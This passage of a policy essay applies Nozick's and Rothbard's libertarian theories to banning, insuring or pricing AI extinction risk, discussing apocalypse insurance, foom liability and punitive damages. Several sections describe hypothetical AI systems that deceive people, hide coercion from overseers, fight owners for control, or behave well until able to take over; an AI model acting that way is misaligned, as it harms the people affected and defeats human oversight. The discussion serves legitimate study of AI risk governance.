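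An AI developer has no way of negotiating with 8.3 billion people, and if it tried, a single holdout could demand most of the profits in return for his signature. But it is fairly clear what many people would say if asked. In the Quinnipiac University Poll survey, 30% of US adults thought that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down. For the first group, the main obstacle to an agreement is their objection to continued development, rather than the difficulty of asking them.

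### Payments in the other direction

In the arrangements above, the person who imposes a risk pays the people exposed to it. Nozick also discussed payments in the other direction, from people who forbid a risky activity to those who have to give it up. An AI company may owe the public money if the state lets it continue, but if the state stops it, the public may owe money to the company or to other people affected by the ban.

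Nozick's main example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might never hurt anyone, but he could have a seizure at the wheel, so his driving is more dangerous than other people's. Nozick thought that others may forbid him to drive but must then compensate him, for example by paying for taxis, because the ban gives them safer roads and puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. Roark (2007), in *Nozick’s Failed Defense of the Just State*, illustrates the amount with invented figures. If driving gives a normal person benefits of $13,000 a year and costs him $8,000, the epileptic should receive the $5,000 difference each year, because he no longer has to run a car.

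In other cases, Nozick thought that people who stop a dangerous activity owe no compensation. If someone is playing Russian roulette on you, you may stop him in self-defence without compensating him. If a manufacturer wants to use an efficient but very risky process, people living near the factory may stop it without compensating the manufacturer for lost profits.

Nozick first tried to explain the difference by saying that driving is an important activity that almost everyone does, and the epileptic merely does it more dangerously. But almost any act counts as ordinary under some description. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, and the factory's process is a dangerous way of earning a living. An AI company could describe its work as writing software, which millions of people do. Its critics could describe the same work, perhaps just as accurately, as building a machine that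 might kill everyone, which very few people do.

Nozick therefore turned from the kind of act to the ban's effect on the person. His principle of compensation holds that people who forbid acts that only might harm others must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages. The ban disadvantages someone if it leaves him worse off than in the normal situation, not just worse off than he would otherwise have been. A man who loses his only way to earn a living is disadvantaged, but one who loses his most profitable option and keeps other good ones is not, even if he loses more money. Nozick admitted that he had no full theory of disadvantage and was not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he hadn't worked out.

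In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield sorts Nozick's cases into three groups. If both sides would gain from a trade, as a shopkeeper and a customer do, anyone who takes the goods by force should pay at least the price that bargaining would have produced. If someone plans a dangerous act only so that others will pay him to give it up, they owe him nothing. The principle of compensation covers the cases in between, where someone has another reason to act but other people would be better off without him.

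Handfield also argues that disadvantage has to be measured objectively, without regard to people's particular tastes. Someone might love hunting down people who have wronged him. When Nozick's protection firm forbids private justice, it compensates him by offering its own protection for no more than he used to spend protecting himself. He is worse off without the enjoyment of the hunt, but he isn't disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

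### Developers who have to stop

AI companies belong in the middle group. They hope to build superintelligence for profit or discovery, not to get others to pay them to stop. If the risk is serious enough to justify a ban, the public owes them compensation only for disadvantages, and a typical company would probably have none. Suppose a company expected to earn $100 billion a year from superintelligence and can earn $20 billion from the models it already sells. The ban costs it $80 billion a year. Like the manufacturer who had to give up his best process, it gets no compensation by Nozick's standard, because it still has a profitable business.

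A company with no other product might go bankrupt. Nozick's test is about how people live, so it makes more sense to apply it to the shareholders and staff than to the company itself. An investor whose shares become worthless has lost money, but he can usually still earn a living as other people do.

This covers only the ban. If the state also seized data centres that the company could safely use for weather forecasting, it would be taking property without protecting anyone, which would be impermissible even if it paid for them.

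A laboratory that announced a dangerous project only to be paid for cancelling it would get no compensation. Nozick compared such offers to those of a neighbour who plans an ugly building on his land just so that you will pay him not to build it. You end up no better off than if he had left you alone. Paying such laboratories would also encourage people to start more of them.

A ban might also affect a researcher who has spent fifteen years learning to train the largest AI models. If she can find an ordinary programming job at a quarter of her salary, she is worse off but not disadvantaged. If she can't do any other work, Nozick thinks others should perhaps compensate her. She could reasonably ask for retraining and a normal income in the meantime, but not for her old salary, and her love of the work wouldn't count.

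Even this claim depends on how dangerous the work is. A hit man with no other trade is owed no compensation for being forbidden to kill. Nozick was willing to consider compensating someone whose only possible enjoyment in life was playing Russian roulette on another person with a 100,000-chamber gun, but he thought a player using an ordinary revolver should get nothing. A 1% chance of death is like one bullet in a gun with 100 chambers, which is much closer to the ordinary revolver.

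### Patients and other users

A patient with a fatal disease might have hoped that superintelligence would find a cure. The ban stops other people from making something she might later have used, but it doesn't forbid her to do anything. The principle of compensation covers people who have to give up an activity of their own, so it gives her no claim, and Nozick's theory gives her no right to have anyone invent a cure. This may seem cruel, but the same theory also leaves all researchers free to stop looking for one.

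Her position would be stronger if the state banned an existing AI tool that she was using to design her own treatment. The state would be stopping her from doing something important to her, while other people remained free to treat their illnesses. Money can't compensate her for dying any more than it can compensate a bystander killed by an AI system. As Roark reads Nozick, people who can't pay the compensation the principle requires may not impose the ban. So the state should either allow such tools or exempt her from the ban, unless her own use would seriously endanger others.

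Most users would have much less to complain about, because stopping the development of new models takes nothing away from people who use the current ones. If the state also withdrew a popular chatbot, its customers would be worse off than before, but they would be in the same position as everyone else.

But that can't be enough to show that nobody owes them anything. If a state banned all driving, no one would be worse off than his neighbours, yet many people would lose their way of getting to work. So the normal situation should include ordinary opportunities that people had before the ban, not just whatever the ban leaves everyone with. Driving is one of those opportunities, but building a superintelligence has never been.

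### When the public would be willing to pay

The principle of compensation also tends to prevent bans on small risks. Nozick noted that if a ban's added safety benefits some people less than the ban disadvantages others, those who benefit will be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation, so the ban won't happen. The same comparison of gains and losses shows whether a ban on superintelligence would be worth its cost even if the public had to pay far more than Nozick required.

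Suppose a worldwide ban would cost AI companies $5 trillion, and the public had to compensate them in full. That is about $600 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. If we again count a death as a loss of $10 million, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person, far more than the $600. But if the ban removed only a one-in-a-million chance, it would be worth just $10 to each person and the public should not pay for it.

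Many people couldn't afford $600, and everyone would prefer that others paid. But at the higher estimates of the risk, a generous settlement with the companies would cost little compared with what it protects. A government might therefore choose to offer one to get a ban passed, even if Nozick's theory doesn't require one.

### Whether compensation can justify force

Roark objects that the principle lets people use force against the innocent. He imagines Luke, a 21-year-old who has done nothing wrong. Using factors including Luke's genes and social environment, geneticists have calculated that he has a more than 90% chance of seriously violating somebody's rights. Roark thinks Nozick's principle would allow people to keep Luke out of free society, and that doing so would violate his rights however much they paid him.

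This is a good objection to the principle, but AI developers aren't much like Luke. He would lose nearly all his freedom because of what a test predicts he will choose to do. An AI developer would have to give up one activity because it is dangerous, and could still do almost anything else.

Warren makes a more basic objection. If rights are side constraints, nobody may cross a person's boundary without his consent, except in a few cases such as an imminent catastrophe. Forcibly stopping someone who has attacked nobody crosses his boundary. Giving him money afterwards doesn't mean he agreed to it, so the ban violates his rights even if he is compensated. Warren quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who distinguished between paying a price and paying compensation. A price makes an exchange permissible because the seller has agreed to it, while compensation is what an aggressor owes for a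 wrong he has already done. Someone who takes a watch and leaves its exact value on the table has still stolen it, because the owner never agreed to sell.

Warren also questions how anyone could work out the right amount of compensation. Without a voluntary sale to reveal a price, somebody has to decide what is fair for people who never agreed to the deal. Warren thinks Nozick has to count the protection firm's services as enough compensation even when someone explicitly refuses them. Roy Childs, the anarchist who wrote the open letter to Rand, joked that Nozick compensates people for their lost rights by giving them the state. An AI researcher given a retraining voucher she didn't want could make a similar complaint.

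The best defence of Nozick is that this criticism assumes what it is supposed to prove. The philosopher Eric Mack made this point about Barnett's argument in correspondence with Warren. If Nozick is right, a ban with proper compensation violates no one's rights, so the money isn't excusing a violation. Nozick had anticipated the reply that you either have a right to forbid something and needn't pay, or have no such right and must not forbid it. He answered that you may have a right to forbid it only if you pay. Similarly, a landlord may be entitled to end a lease early only if he refunds a month's rent, and he doesn't wrong the tenant if he does so. But a lease has such terms because both sides agreed to them, and Nozick has to show that natural rights can have them without any agreement.

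Mack distinguishes between rights that work as boundaries, which others may not cross, and rights that work as liabilities, which others may cross if they pay compensation. He and Warren both think that Nozick slides from the first kind to the second. But Mack also suggests that we could read Nozick as starting with liabilities and arguing that most rights should be boundaries. Nozick's points about price, fear and injuries that nobody can compensate would then be reasons for turning a liability into a boundary. These reasons apply strongly to the right not to be killed, but much less to an epileptic's freedom to drive, because taxis can replace most of what he loses. On this reading, a boundary would protect the people whom an AI company endangers, and the company would have at most a claim to be paid for stopping.

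The drawback of this defence is that it makes the strength of a right depend partly on the consequences of respecting it. Warren argues that once rights can be overridden for such reasons, there is no principled limit to overriding them, and they become one more item in a cost-benefit analysis. He thinks this happened to Nozick himself, who by 1989 called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and defended taxes for social programmes. Warren also objects that Nozick lets the protection firm forbid methods of justice merely because it has too little information about their reliability. If a state could treat technologies the same way, it could forbid almost any new technology.

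Even if Warren is right about the principle of compensation, a ban on AI may not need it. The principle applies to people like the epileptic driver, whom others may stop from driving only if they pay compensation. If training a superintelligence is more like pointing a loaded revolver at a stranger, people may stop it in self-defence and owe the developer nothing. Warren, who shares much of Rothbard's suspicion of force against risky conduct, thinks that self-defence should depend on whether someone has begun an aggressive act, in the everyday sense, not on the probability of harm. By this test, you may defend yourself against an armed robber who tries to enter your home, but not against known robbers who are meeting for pizza, even if their meeting makes a robbery more likely. But Warren concedes in a footnote that the test doesn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments,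 and training a superintelligence would be a dangerous science experiment.

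## Extinction risk as an unpaid cost: liability, insurance and advance payment

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to the activity producing it. Soares gives the example of a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. Suppose the factory earns its owner $5 million a year and does $8 million of damage to other people's health. It makes people $3 million worse off overall, but the owner has no financial reason to stop because other people bear the damage. If he has to pay for it, he will look for a cleaner process or close the factory. Many libertarians like this solution because nobody needs to tell him how to run his business.

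AI developers have a similar incentive. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, Weil, a law professor, describes a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss to the world's 8.3 billion people is $83 billion, so the project isn't worth the risk. But even a company worth $2 trillion has an expected loss of only $2 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. Its staff and shareholders would die too, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

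Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus. An investor who dislikes the risk can refuse to buy the shares, but other people bear the same risk of extinction without being asked.

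### Why ordinary damages fall short

Tort law lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, usually for compensation. But some companies are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay it. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 million, since a court can't take more than its $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million to remove the danger. If the danger is extinction, the company expects to pay nothing, because nobody will survive to sue.

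Insurance can solve the problem for smaller accidents. Suppose each of 100 chemical hauliers has $1 million and a 1% chance of causing a $10 million spill. If each pays $100,000 into a pool, the pool can cover the one expected spill. This works because the hauliers who have no accident help pay for the one who does. But an insurer could sell a policy against extinction for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay a claim.

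Disasters that leave most people alive can also be too large to insure. Weil told AXRP that policies usually cover at most around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The legal news service Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* described the filing as a message to insurers, who are still trying to understand the technology.

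Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose what they invested but not their houses or savings. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick thought that a corporation could limit its liability to people who choose to deal with it, because they can take or leave its terms. But he held that its liability to outsiders would be unlimited, and presumed that it would buy insurance to cover this. A bank that lends to an AI company agrees to limited liability as part of the deal, but a farmer in Malawi who has never heard of the company has not agreed to it.

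Nozick's rule would let outsiders claim damages from shareholders' personal wealth. This would help with medium-sized disasters, because investors would watch the company more carefully. But it would only raise the limit on damages from the company's assets to its shareholders' assets, and it would make no difference after an extinction.

### Apocalypse insurance

Soares's answer is "apocalypse insurance". Before any disaster, an AI company would pay every person whose life it puts at risk, while they could still use the money. The more likely the company was to kill them, the more it would owe, so careful companies would pay less. Soares suggests that large prediction markets, where people bet real money on future events, might estimate the risk.

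Calling this insurance is a little misleading, because the company is buying permission to take a risk, as in Nozick's option of compensating everyone exposed. An insurer collects small premiums from many customers and pays large sums to the few who suffer losses, but here nobody pools risk or makes a claim. Soares compares the arrangement to an airline that might owe the people under its routes a very small sum for the chance that a plane will fall on them. The bill would give the airline a reason to use safer planes.

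To see what an AI company might owe, one can start with the figure that US agencies use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. $14.2 million is in fact the current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated for inflation and income. The country had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The price of exposing all of them to a 1% chance of death is therefore

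1% × $14.2 million × 341.8 million ≈ $48.5 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table shows how long Anthropic would take to earn the price of various risks at that rate, if it had no other expenses.

| Chance of extinction | Owed to each American | Owed to all Americans | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
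|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $14 | $4.9 billion | About 3 weeks |
| 0.38% | $54,000 | $18.4 trillion | About 230 years |
| 1% | $142,000 | $48.5 trillion | About 600 years |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $485 trillion | About 6,000 years |

Anthropic also has other expenses. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss for the quarter, and EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Selling the whole company wouldn't raise enough either. The valuation it was seeking, $2 trillion according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026), is about 4% of the price of a 1% risk, and that price leaves out the 96% of people who live in other countries.

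One commenter on Soares's post reached a much lower figure. The commenter took the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, valued the world at 20 times its annual output, and had AI companies pay in 77 equal yearly instalments. If world output is about $100 trillion, the bill for all AI companies together is

0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year.

That would be a heavy but perhaps not impossible burden. The calculation counts only economic output, and the commenter called it a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. If we instead value each of 8.3 billion lives at $14.2 million, the same method gives about $5.8 trillion a year.

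The price thus depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on AI systems that escape human control, draws on a 2004 estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion by valuing each life at only $50,000. At that value, a company would owe each person $500 for imposing a 1% chance of death, and few Americans would accept that.

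Even $14.2 million may be too low for this purpose. It is based on how people value small risks, and someone who would accept $142 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death probably wouldn't accept $14.2 million for certain death. Also, people may pay much less to avoid a risk than they would demand for accepting it. A poor man might only be able to pay $500 to escape a 1% chance of death, but refuse $50,000 to face it. If he has a right not to face it, the relevant amount is what he would demand.

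### Charging for near misses

If companies can't afford to pay everyone in advance, the law could instead make them pay when their systems come close to disaster. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks there would be many near misses for each such catastrophe, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take precautions that also made the catastrophe less likely.

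Owners would face strict liability, which means that a victim doesn't have to show that the owner was careless. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way. Owners would also have to carry insurance. When an AI system harmed someone, its owner would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that the owner monitored it negligently.

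Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, and an AI system steals $2 million. If theft is the only condition present, the owner owes $9 million. If the system was also an agent that deceived people and fought its owners for control, he owes $243 million. With all eight conditions, he owes $19.7 billion. Hanson later added that most of the excess should go to a much more diffuse group than the victims. That suits a theory of rights, because such a near miss endangers everybody, not just the person the system stole from.

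Hanson is less worried about AI than many supporters of such measures, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, said he could see the plan "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. Another blog post, also called *foom liability*, proposes that the most ambitious AI companies should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought Hanson's plan would amount to a near-total ban. If insurers won't cover much more than $10 billion, a requirement near $100 billion might still amount to such a ban.

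### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, has a similar plan, but would let a jury estimate the danger directly and use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, each of whom suffers a loss of $100,000.

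Compensation would come to $10 million. If the jury also found that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The company would owe this money even though the catastrophe didn't happen, because it couldn't have covered the damages if it had.

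The award makes the company bear the full risk only if such a lawsuit is certain. If the system had just a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit, the company's expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, twice what insurers usually cover. Scholars of law and economics have long made a related argument for punitive damages, that wrongdoers should pay more when they are likely to escape a lawsuit.

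A libertarian might also question giving the $2 billion to the participants. They are entitled to compensation for what the drug did to them, but the catastrophe would have killed or injured other people. If being put at risk wronged those people, the money is owed to them. Dividing it among everyone alive would give each person only about 24 cents, so the payment would mainly serve to deter, whoever receives it.

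Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula was fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and many of them come in degrees, such as a system that might improve itself only slightly. Weil's approach targets the size of the risk more directly, but requires a jury to estimate the chance of something that never happened. He thinks juries could hear expert witnesses, as they do in other technical cases, and that their mistakes would matter little unless the mistakes were consistently in one direction.

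Current US law is an obstacle to this approach. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them a high multiple of compensation. The punitive damages in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation. Even ordinary damages could be difficult to get, because a victim who sues for negligence must usually identify a precaution that the company should have taken, and nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Courts also focus on how carefully an activity was done. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems, and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the larger changes.

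Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, and he rejects a cap on liability like the one for nuclear power. A company could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. This gives a cautious outsider a say before anything goes wrong. But Weil acknowledges that this requirement is partly regulation. A libertarian who accepts liability because it responds to actual harm still needs a reason to stop an uninsured company that has harmed nobody.

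### Can anyone price the risk?

All of these schemes require some estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. Prediction markets are a poor way to estimate extinction risk because anyone who bets on extinction can never collect. An optimist could instead pay a pessimist $100 now and receive a larger sum in ten years if the world survives. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10% should be willing to repay up to $111. But that is a return of only about 1% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary interest.

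Weil points out that any policy for reducing the risk requires an estimate of it, and that a jury at least gets to see how a particular system failed. Disagreement over the estimate also matters less than it seems to for apocalypse insurance, because Anthropic couldn't pay what a company would owe Americans at a risk of either 0.1% ($4.9 trillion) or 10% ($485 trillion). A full year of its revenue would cover a risk to Americans of about 1 in 60,000, so it could afford to continue only if the danger were far below what most surveys suggest.

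Some people would refuse to accept the risk at any price. For a woman with young children and $50 million in the bank, more money may not buy anything worth risking her children's lives. If the company needs everyone's agreement, she can stop it. If a court can override her, apocalypse insurance is no longer a voluntary trade.

A defender of apocalypse insurance can say that a person's refusal of payment should count only when the risk is serious enough to violate her rights. But if the risk of extinction is 1%, a libertarian should accept that her refusal can stop the company. Apocalypse insurance is then a ban unless everybody accepts the money, which is unlikely.

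### Paying with the future

Soares would let companies pay partly by borrowing against the wealth that superintelligence might create. The commenter who calculated the $100 billion figure saw a loophole. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe and leave the rest to humanity could offer to keep only 9%. On paper, the extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the company would have given up nothing it already had and would still be endangering everyone.

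One solution is to accept only money that somebody will lend now. People could spend it immediately, and the lender would lose it if superintelligence made no profit. It would be hard to find a lender with $48.5 trillion. Soares also questions how much of the future a company is entitled to borrow against. If a safer group would have built superintelligence three years later, the reckless company has contributed only three years of benefits.

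The commenter also had the opposite worry, that the price could block a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia. But if utopia is really that likely, the developer can offer shares in it to the people whose lives he would risk and let them decide. If they refuse, he has failed to persuade them that the risk is worth taking.

### Disasters without a warning

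Hanson's and Weil's schemes depend on small accidents happening before large ones. A deceptive AI system might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to take over, leaving no near miss to charge for. Companies might also learn to prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, they could train a model not to get caught lying to customers without making it more honest.

Weil accepts that both dangers are real. He replies that the threat of damages can work even if no case ever comes to court, as long as companies think one might. To discourage superficial fixes, he would award the highest damages in cases where preventing the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. These replies don't help if a company is confident that its system will either behave well or kill everyone, because the company then expects to pay nothing, just as it would under ordinary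 tort law.

### When anything can be an externality

Some libertarians distrust the idea of making people pay for externalities, because almost anything can count as one. A vegetarian could charge his neighbour for the distress her barbecues cause him, and a preacher could charge her for an earthquake he expects her dancing to cause.

A natural-rights libertarian can answer by charging only for harms that violate rights. Distressing someone doesn't violate their rights, so the vegetarian has no claim. If dancing caused an earthquake that destroyed the preacher's house, it would violate his rights, but his complaint fails because he has no evidence that dancing causes earthquakes. The complaint against AI companies is the same type as the preacher's, so a court would have to judge it by the evidence. This answer isn't open to libertarians who argue only from consequences, since they care about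 all harms, including those that violate no rights.

### How much to spend on safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers what people should spend to protect themselves, assuming somebody will develop advanced AI anyway. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

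In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. She gets less enjoyment now from each dollar she spends on safety, but a better chance of living to enjoy the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good either way, which gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets *v* at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and a cautious *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income.

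The full model accounts for how the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. In the main version, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the initial risk is 1% but spending can remove at most a fifth of it.

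Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones varied them across 10 million simulations, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. In 33.1% of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. With an initial risk of 0.1% and the main version's other assumptions, for example, the best amount is zero. So the disagreement over probability matters more here than for apocalypse insurance, where even a 0.1% risk costs more than a company can pay.

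These figures give no weight to future generations. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article by Gilson (2026). Jones said in the article that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a planner maximising people's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. If developing such AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone when it took over, their planner would go ahead only if the chance of extinction was below 0.28%. An earlier paper by Jones was more favourable to developers, finding that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. But the benefits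 may come later than the dangers. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that tasks which still need humans will delay the large gains in growth, while an AI system that is superhuman only at software could already help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

A rights-based libertarian can't take a policy directly from these models. In Jones's model one typical person chooses for everybody, and in Growiec and Prettner's a planner does, but actual people never agreed to either choice. Jones also doesn't settle who should pay. He suggests that a tax on the chips used for AI might fund safety research, which would put some of the cost on developers. But the tax would charge a weather forecaster as much per chip as a company building superintelligence, and the people at risk would receive no payment. Even if people might be wise to spend 15.8% of their income on protecting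 themselves, they could still reasonably ask whoever puts them at risk to pay for that protection or to stop.

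## Using force before any harm has happened

If a developer will neither pay nor stop, the people he endangers may want to stop him by force. To prevent extinction, they would have to act before he had harmed anyone, and libertarians disagree about how early defensive force is permissible.

### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard set the strictest terms. He thought you may defend yourself against a robber who draws a gun and demands your wallet, even if the robber hasn't touched you, because the threat is equivalent to an attack. But in a chapter reprinted by Mises Daily as *The Right to Self-Defense*, he insisted that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown in an overt act. Under this rule, you may not shoot a man across the street because his angry look makes you expect an attack. Rothbard also required anyone who uses force in self-defence to prove that the aggression had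 begun.

Rothbard feared that a looser standard would excuse almost anything. Supporters of Prohibition argued that banning alcohol defended people because drinkers commit more crimes. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the state could force everyone to take vitamins, because people who go without them become irritable and might commit more crimes.

The same fear lay behind Rothbard's 1977 objection to Nozick's ban on risky conduct. With such a ban, he wrote in the Mises Daily version of *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, "the sky is then the limit". A state could lock up all the teenagers in a group with a high crime rate until they grew out of it, and compensate them with healthy food, playgrounds and lessons in a trade. Rothbard also denied that anyone can measure most risks, except in cases like lotteries and roulette wheels, where nearly identical random events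 happen many times. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so he would presumably have dismissed every estimate of the chance that one will kill us.

Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, added that the plaintiff must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant caused an invasion of his person or property, and that a statistical link isn't enough. He thought, for example, that higher rates of lung cancer among smokers did not prove that smoking causes it. He argued that if a court can't tell whether someone is committing aggression, it should leave him alone.

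Rothbard asked whether requiring people to wait for an overt act before using force exposes everyone to undue risk. He answered that life is always risky and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. The rule makes people less safe from attackers, but safer from nervous neighbours who might mistake them for attackers.

Rothbard's claim that the law can't reduce total risk is reasonable for street fights, since anyone might be attacked and anyone might look suspicious. It is much weaker for AI, because very few people will ever run a laboratory that the state might close by mistake, while everyone would die if the state waited too long. Rothbard would object that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare the developer's risk with everyone else's. But if nobody can compare or add up risks, he has no basis for claiming that the law can't reduce the total.

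A critic at Econlib complained that Rothbard's 1982 article "completely vitiated" his hard line on pollution. Rothbard still gave people an absolute right against pollution of their property, but he made it very difficult to enforce. A right against extinction would be even harder to enforce if the plaintiff had to prove that the disaster was going to happen.

Rothbard doesn't require harm to have happened before you use force. In his view, you may shoot a man who points a gun at you before he fires, and you have to prove only that he pointed it, not that he would have hit you. The difficulty with AI is deciding which actions are equivalent to pointing the gun. According to Mises Wire, many libertarians are confused about how to tell a mere threat from an immediate one.

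### Nozick's two dangerous neighbours

Nozick needed another way to avoid Rothbard's slippery slope. If his protection firm could forbid unreliable methods of justice, critics might ask why it couldn't also forbid people from joining a rival firm, since the rival might grow strong and turn violent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he answered with an example about war.

Suppose a country has started the countdown on a new device that has a 0.025 chance of conquering its neighbour and will otherwise do nothing. Nozick thought that the neighbour is permitted to attack first, or to demand that the country dismantle the device. Suppose instead that the country is only building up its army, and that neutral experts put the chance of an eventual attack at the same 0.025. Nozick thought that the neighbour is then not permitted to attack.

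The probabilities are equal, so they can't explain the difference. Nozick's explanation was that the device needs no further decision once the countdown has begun, whereas the army will invade only if its leaders later decide to do wrong. He suggested that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless without a further major decision to commit a wrong, unless the agent plans the act as a prelude to that wrong. The test is to imagine the agent unalterably set against wrongdoing and see whether any danger remains. An army with such leaders would threaten nobody, but the device might still conquer the neighbour.

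An act that passes this test is dangerous enough to forbid only if the chance of harm is also high enough, wherever the threshold lies.

Nozick considered stricter versions of the principle. One would let others forbid only the last wrong decision that the harm requires. Another would make them wait for the last clear point at which the agent could reverse that decision. He didn't choose between them, because all of them would protect people who wanted to join a rival firm. He also didn't offer a theory of why further decisions matter so much. One plausible reason is that a person, unlike a roulette wheel, can still decide not to do wrong, and using force against him before he decides treats him as though he had already chosen.

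### Training, deployment, publication and construction

Nozick's test is clearest when applied to deploying a system that may escape its owners' control. Even if no one at the company would ever choose to hurt people, deployment would still be dangerous, because the system might do things its owners don't want. If the chance of killing people is high enough, others may forbid the deployment.

Training is harder to judge. If a model can't affect the outside world until somebody deploys it, a developer who is determined never to deploy an unsafe model endangers no one by training it. The state would then have to allow the training and forbid only the release. But developers now train and test many models by letting them run programs and carry out long tasks. If a model can escape during this work, starting the training run may be the last human decision before the harm.

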